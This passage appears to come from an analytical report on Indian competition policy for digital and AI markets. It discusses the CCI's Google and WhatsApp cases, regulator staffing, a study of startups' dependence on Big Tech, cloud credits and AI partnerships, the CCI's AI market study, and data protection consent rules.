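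The argument for structural remedies does not depend on whether fines deter. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells on it has a constant reason to favour its own goods. Regulators can order it to treat other sellers fairly, but would then have to monitor it indefinitely. Separating the two businesses removes the motive but can also remove benefits, such as products that work well together. The submission doesn't discuss how the CCI should weigh these benefits.

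### The Google Android and WhatsApp cases

The CCI already issues behavioural orders under the 2002 Act, and companies have appealed against them in two of its largest digital cases. In October 2022 the CCI fined Google Rs 1,338 crore for abusing its position in Android, partly by making phone manufacturers pre-install a set of Google apps. In March 2023 the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT), which hears appeals against the CCI, upheld the fine but cancelled some of the orders. ThePrint reported that Google no longer had to host competing app stores on its Play Store or let users remove its pre-installed apps. Google has paid the fine. Both sides went to the Supreme Court, where the CCI wants the cancelled orders restored, according to BusinessWorld's *Google faces lengthy SC battle over Rs 1338 cr penalty*. The case was still pending in August 2025, and it is unclear whether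 the court has ruled since.

The WhatsApp case concerns a 2021 privacy policy that users had to accept to keep using the service. In November 2024 the CCI fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, Rs 213 crore and banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. A year later the NCLAT upheld the fine but lifted the ban (Thyagarajan, *NCLAT sets aside CCI ban on WhatsApp-Meta data sharing for advertising*). The tribunal also rejected the finding that Meta had used its position in messaging to protect its advertising business. In December 2025 it clarified that WhatsApp must still give users a choice about data sharing for all purposes outside WhatsApp, including advertising (Fox Mandal, *WhatsApp to comply with data sharing directions*).

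Meta and the CCI both appealed. On 3 February 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) barred anyone from withdrawing the fine Meta had deposited and set the final hearing for 15 April. Later that month Meta and WhatsApp dropped their request to suspend the tribunal's directions and promised to comply with them by 16 March, according to a second order from the court. The outcome of the final hearing is unclear.

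The WhatsApp case supports Suri and her co-authors on fines. The Rs 213 crore fine was about $25 million, or roughly six hours of Meta's profit at its 2023 rate. The order on user choice matters far more, because it affects how WhatsApp handles the data of all its users in India. The case also strengthens their argument about mergers, since in 2024 the CCI was dealing with data flows between two companies whose merger it had never reviewed.

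Both cases also expose a difficulty with their proposal. The NCLAT kept the fines but removed some of the strongest behavioural orders, so the kind of remedy they favour has been harder to defend in court. Writing such remedies into a new law might help, but the CCI would still have to justify each one. In the WhatsApp case, the tribunal also rejected a finding about using strength in one market to protect another, which is close to the reasoning behind envelopment. A merger regulator would have to make a similar argument before the conduct had taken place.

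Appeals can also reduce or overturn fines. In a separate case about Play Store billing, the NCLAT cut Google's fine from Rs 936 crore to Rs 217 crore by counting only Play Store revenue, according to The Law Reporters' *India’s Supreme Court Admits Appeals in Google Play Store Antitrust Case*. Across all industries, the CCI had imposed fines of Rs 20,350 crore by April 2025, and appeal courts had suspended or dismissed 91% of that amount. The CCI had collected nearly all of the rest. Appeals may therefore account for much of the weakness of Indian fines, and neither a higher maximum fine nor a new type of remedy would fix that.

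### Too few investigators

Nayyar and colleagues warned that new powers would achieve little without more staff, and they also wanted the CCI to hire software engineers, data scientists and other technical specialists. Of the 195 approved posts at the CCI and its investigative arm, the Director General's office, 71 were vacant. The UK regulator had more than 800 permanent staff, South Korea's about 600, and the European Commission's competition department more than 870. The comparison is rough because the UK regulator also enforces consumer law.

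The shortage has since grown worse. The Standing Committee on Finance reported in August 2025 that 113 of the 195 posts were filled. The Director General's office had 13 staff for 41 posts in 2024-25, down from 23 staff two years earlier. The CCI has asked for 55 more posts, but it has struggled to fill the existing ones despite repeated recruitment drives. The ministry's top official acknowledged that government pay is below the market rate. The Digital Markets Division, which the CCI approved in September 2024, has a core team of seven.

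This makes the merger proposals harder to carry out. Checking a deal for envelopment takes longer than comparing market shares, because it means studying data, user behaviour and markets the buyer has not yet entered. The 2023 amendment also shortened the time limit for merger decisions from 210 days to 150. If the CCI misses the deadline, the deal goes through automatically.

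## AI markets: startups' dependence on Big Tech, data and access to knowledge

In AI, a large company can gain influence over a smaller one without a merger, by supplying computing power, sharing data or making small investments, and the CCI may never learn of the arrangement. In *How Concentration Kills Innovation*, Nayyar and Suri (2025) examine how such dependence affects Indian startups. Their discussion note combines their own account of Big Tech's hold on AI, figures from a sample of startups, and a summary of a round table. None of the figures measures dependence on AI in particular.

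### The startup sample

With help from two research assistants, Nayyar and Suri reviewed 419 startups. As Nayyar and Suri explain on the CIS website, they analysed three seasons of *Shark Tank India*, a television programme in which founders ask a panel of investors for money. They report three main findings:

- Over 87% of the startups (about 365) depended on at least one Big Tech intermediary.
- Only 5% (about 21) were multi-sided platforms, which serve two groups at once, as Google serves advertisers and people who search. Most of the others sold directly to businesses or consumers.
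- Startups with previous funding were about 60% likelier than the others to secure another round.

A television programme is likely to favour products that viewers can understand quickly, such as snacks and cosmetics, over companies that run data centres or train AI models. That alone could explain much of why the share of platforms is low.

Nayyar and Suri also did not publish a rule for deciding what counts as dependence. A game that reaches its players only through Google's app store depends heavily on Google, while a snack company that advertises on Instagram could move its budget elsewhere. If both count, the 87% measures how widely startups use Big Tech's services, but not how many would be in trouble if the terms of those services got worse. A better measure would include how easily each startup could switch. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes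 a dashboard that tracks switching, access to strategic inputs, market power, innovation and the entry of new companies.

The funding gap could come from differences in quality. Suppose 80 of 100 strong startups and 20 of 100 weak ones have raised money before. Investors now back 45% of the strong startups and 20% of the weak ones, regardless of funding history. Of the 100 previously funded startups, 36 strong and 4 weak ones get money, or 40 in total. Of the other 100, 9 strong and 16 weak ones do, or 25 in total. The previously funded startups are 60% more likely to get money, even though earlier funding did not improve any startup's chances.

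### What the participants said

Nayyar and Suri presented the findings at a 75-minute online round table with entrepreneurs, economists, policy professionals and consultants on startup funding. They don't name the participants or say how many there were, and they summarise the discussion without attributing remarks, so it is hard to know how widely the group shared any view.

The participants thought that startups and Big Tech benefit each other in theory, but that concentration gives the large companies much more power. App stores were their main example. A startup needs a listing on Google's store but has no say over how the store shares revenue, displays advertisements or handles payments. They also mentioned single sign-on, which lets people use a Google account to log in to other companies' services, and technical barriers to leaving a cloud provider.

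They gave reasons why so few Indian companies challenge Big Tech directly. Very little private funding in India goes to deep technology, and most of that goes to applications rather than infrastructure or foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. Indian investors are also wary of projects that need a lot of money or compete with established companies. Developers of foundation models therefore tend to rely on government grants and foreign investment, including partnerships with the largest cloud companies.

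On the funding gap, they said investors treat earlier funding, a government grant or a link to an elite university as a sign of creditworthiness. This suggests that investors' habits could produce the gap without Big Tech's involvement.

In their own conclusion, Nayyar and Suri put more of the blame on Big Tech. They argue that its early lead lets it acquire promising startups or draw them into partnerships. They also argue that a shortage of patient capital holds back slower, more disruptive innovation. This shortage is partly a separate problem, because stricter competition law would not make Indian investors more willing to wait for returns.

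### Routes to control over AI

Nayyar and Suri argue that cloud credits, which are free or discounted computing, steer startups and researchers towards building on AI models that Big Tech owns. This is the most direct route to dependence on these companies that they describe.

Suppose a startup uses its cloud credits to build a product around one provider's database and AI tools. When the credits run out, another provider offers the same computing for 2 lakh (200,000) rupees a month less. Moving would cost 60 lakh rupees in engineering work, which would take 30 months to recover. If the startup has cash for only 18 months, it stays. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that startups in India found it difficult to move their data between clouds, and that the use of credits and discounts was not always transparent. But credits also let founders test ideas they could not otherwise afford to test,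 so banning them could leave some startups worse off.

Nayyar and Suri argue that Big Tech also influences startups through its corporate venture funds, because independent investors follow these funds in choosing which innovations to back. An investor who expects to sell a startup to Google has reason to prefer one that complements Google's products over one that competes with them. The research they link to for this appears to be about Canadian startups, and their own sample has no data on who the investors were.

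They cite the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which in 2024 found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments in foundation models involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. The number shows how closely connected the industry is, but it doesn't measure how much control each deal gives.

Participants at the round table were most worried about startups with valuable data of their own. For example, a startup with a unique collection of crop photographs might share it with a cloud provider in return for discounted computing. The provider could then train a competing model on the photographs while the startup still depended on the provider's servers.

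The participants also discussed reverse killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a technology and uses it to get ahead of possible challengers. In an ordinary killer acquisition, the company buys a potential rival and shuts it down. Economists usually apply the reverse term to cases where the buyer would otherwise have built its own version, so the purchase leaves customers with one product instead of two. But the purchase may also bring the technology to more people, and the prospect of a sale encourages founders to start companies. Nayyar and Suri give no Indian example, so the idea remains a theory of harm to test.

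Malik and Jain had made a similar argument in *AI and competition* in February 2024. They pointed out that Microsoft held no conventional shares in OpenAI at the time, only a right to part of a subsidiary's profits, and that such agreements may have escaped merger review. ICRIER's *AI Markets and Competition in India* lists Big Tech's partnerships, investments and acquisitions among Indian startups. That list would be a better starting point for studying these routes than a television sample.

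### Free AI subscriptions from telecom companies

Later in 2025, Suri and Kathuria wrote about distribution in *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition*. They discuss how Airtel, India's second-largest telecom company, offered its 390 million users a free year of the premium version of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Perplexity then became the most downloaded app on Apple's store.

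Suri and Kathuria compare the offer with Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free access to selected websites, which the Indian telecom regulator stopped about a decade ago. They worry that telecom companies could decide which AI services succeed, because people tend to keep whatever a company sets up for them. They also point to the sensitive personal data that Perplexity would gain. They want the authorities to demand full transparency about such partnerships and judge each on its merits.

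They address the objection that Perplexity might challenge Google, and call this very unlikely. Perplexity depends on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its investors include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. These ties are a reason to doubt its independence, but it is less exposed with three model suppliers to choose from than it would be with one. They also call deals like Airtel's exclusive "by definition", although Airtel's customers could still install ChatGPT or Gemini.

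### Who controls the leading models

In the same article, Suri and Kathuria describe the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "controlled by Big Tech". By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Google is a Big Tech company as Suri and her co-authors use the term. The other two are newer companies that have reached the top of a market Nayyar and Suri expected established companies to dominate.

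The newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic have both needed Big Tech's help. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) attributes their partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon to the growing amount of computing that large models require. According to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all invested significantly in Anthropic.

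This gives the cloud companies influence, since they could raise prices or favour their own models when computing is scarce, but it doesn't establish control. Anthropic may be able to play its three cloud investors off against each other because they compete, and Google has lost customers to Anthropic despite investing in it. Both companies are better described as dependent on Big Tech for computing and capital than as controlled by it.

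The distinction affects what India should regulate. The draft Bill's list includes cloud services but not foundation models. If the problem is computing, the CCI could use the cloud category. If OpenAI and Anthropic have become gatekeepers, rules aimed at the five older companies would not cover them.

Indian startups also have alternatives to these suppliers. Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026) describes a survey of 308 stakeholders by the policy think tank The Dialogue, which found significant reliance on open-source models. A startup can run these models on any suitable cloud, though it still has to pay for the computing. The survey also found that a shortage of skilled workers and a lack of standardised data constrained Indian AI more than market concentration did. This is direct evidence against treating Big Tech as the main constraint, but it does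 not rule out harm from concentration, because a founder may notice unfilled jobs more readily than a product that investors never funded.

Competition law cannot address some of India's dependence. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes how the United States extended its strategic controls from chips to frontier models. Even in a perfectly competitive market, an Indian startup could lose access to a model because of a US government decision.

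### Contract reviews and public infrastructure

Of the remedies raised at the round table, reviewing private contracts between Big Tech and startups best fits these routes. The review would cover minority investments and partnerships, and the CCI could look for terms that make a startup use a single cloud provider, hand over its data or offer itself to the investor before any other buyer. Nayyar and Suri don't say which contracts companies would have to disclose, and the CCI could not read them all with its present staff. In their conclusion, they leave open how merger review should adapt to AI partnerships.

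The participants also suggested new theories of harm for markets where no single company is dominant. Collective abuse of dominance would cover several companies that together dominate a market, such as three cloud providers with similar restrictive terms. Abuse of superior bargaining power would cover a company that doesn't dominate its market but can still dictate terms to a business that relies on it. Both theories would make it harder for a company to know in advance whether its contracts were lawful. The other suggestions were ex-ante rules, research on whether fines work, and market studies of particular sectors.

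The technological remedy is public infrastructure that works across companies. The examples were the payments system UPI and the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), a government-backed network that connects buyers and sellers across different apps. Many participants preferred ONDC's technical design to UPI's but doubted that better design would be enough. A public network that arrives late would struggle to displace a company that already has the users, and Big Tech could find new technical ways to exclude small rivals. Nayyar and Suri still call for open-source, interoperable platforms, but ask how to protect and fund them over the long term.

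Suri has since taken up this question for computing. Franz, in *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back*, reports that Suri, Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist are studying whether open cloud computing, built as public infrastructure, could be an alternative to the concentrated market. A fellowship from the European AI & Society Fund supports their work. Carnegie Endowment describes one such Indian project, Open Cloud Compute, in which technologists in Bengaluru want to apply the country's experience with public digital systems to computing.

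In principle, common standards could let a startup move its work between many small data centres, as UPI lets people pay across apps. But payment messages cost almost nothing to send, while AI computing needs expensive chips, most of which a network of small providers would still have to buy from Nvidia. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, which summarises the work of all eight fellowship teams, warns that national AI programmes can direct public money into structures that strengthen the companies they were meant to challenge. It is unclear what Suri's team concluded.

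### The CCI's AI market study

The CCI published its own study of AI and competition on 6 October 2025, after work that began in April 2024, according to Economic Laws Practice's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025). The Management Development Institute, the business school now studying the draft Bill's thresholds, carried out the research.

The CCI's figures, which Nayyar reproduces in an April 2026 article, are better evidence of concentration than the *Shark Tank India* sample. Nvidia has 88% of the Indian market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold nearly 65% of the computing market and about 46% of the data layer. About two-thirds of Indian AI startups build applications, 20% work on data, 10% on computing infrastructure and only 3% on foundation models. This split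 fits what the round table heard about where investors put their money, although market shares don't show whether concentration caused it.

The CCI shares some of the concerns of Nayyar and Suri of CIS. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Commission released market study report* lists exclusive partnerships and ecosystem lock-in among the risks that the CCI identified. The CCI also identified two risks that Nayyar and Suri don't discuss, price discrimination, where software charges customers different prices, and collusion through AI. Pricing programs could learn not to undercut one another because this is more profitable, even though no manager has agreed to fix prices.

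The main disagreement is over what to do. TT&A's *Competition, October 2025* (2025) describes the CCI's approach as "light touch". According to Rediff's *CCI Market Study*, the CCI suggested that companies audit their own AI systems for competition problems, and that the CCI itself build up its technical skills and set up a think tank on digital markets. An honest self-audit could catch a pricing program that has learned to collude, but it is much less likely to help with cloud lock-in, which a company may have chosen as a business strategy.

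Nayyar criticises the study for keeping to ex-post enforcement and a narrow, price-based idea of consumer welfare even though it found concentration. He thanks Suri for feedback on the article, but the criticism is his own.

Kaur, the CCI's chairperson, defended a cautious approach in February 2026. She called the AI ecosystem opaque and said it needed more accountability, but warned against copying foreign rules or overregulating a growing startup sector, according to Rediff's *AI ecosystem opaque, needs accountability* (2026). Nayyar also wants to protect startups, but he worries more about their dependence on large suppliers.

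### Virtual assistants as gatekeepers

Nayyar and colleagues raised a related concern in the 2024 submission when they asked for virtual assistants, which the DMA already covers, to be added to the draft Bill's list. They argued that Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta had concentrated power in this market through their early start and their data, and could control people's access to knowledge and decide which businesses they see.

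A conventional search for a plumber might return ten links, while a voice assistant might name only one plumber. The assistant's provider therefore has more influence over the choice, and the customer is less likely to notice if it favours a partner. The submission relies on older research for this point, including a 2016 paper on digital assistants, and gives no Indian example.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions directly, have since made the concern more important, but their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not on the submission's list of companies. Adding virtual assistants would probably be the simplest way to bring chatbots under the draft Bill, provided the definition covered written questions as well as spoken ones.

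The startup note, the submission and the data protection comments that Suri co-signed do not discuss AI and copyright or treat the Global South as a separate subject.

### Consent and data protection

The draft Bill would have stopped an SSDE from combining personal data from its different services, or letting third parties use the data, without consent. Nayyar and colleagues supported the rule because companies can compete on privacy as well as price, but they thought its definition of consent was too weak. For ordinary users, the definition relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, which doesn't require companies to tell people about transfers to third parties or out of India, or how long they will keep the data.

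They also wanted the definition of consent to deal with dark patterns, designs that push people into a choice, such as a pre-ticked box. India had issued guidelines on these in 2023, which the Bill could have used. They wanted the Bill itself to define consent for business users, after open consultation, whereas the draft left the CCI to define it later.

Better consent rules would protect users but might do little for competition. If most people click "agree", a company with a search engine, a video service and a phone operating system can still combine far more data than a startup can. Asking for permission may even be easier for a company whose users are already logged in.

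In March 2025 Suri and four colleagues commented on the draft rules under the data protection Act, in a submission that the Centre for Internet and Society published. The comment most relevant to AI concerned research, which the draft exempted from parts of the Act. They warned that a Google or Meta laboratory could claim the exemption and keep its results private, and suggested conditions such as publishing the results or showing a public interest.

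They also asked for explicit consent when the most significant data companies collect information, and for easier ways to correct data or withdraw consent. They wanted clearer rules on audits and impact assessments so that startups could comply more easily. They criticised the government's power to demand information from companies, arguing that the rule was too broad and lacked the safeguards of necessity and proportionality. The government notified the final rules on 14 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).
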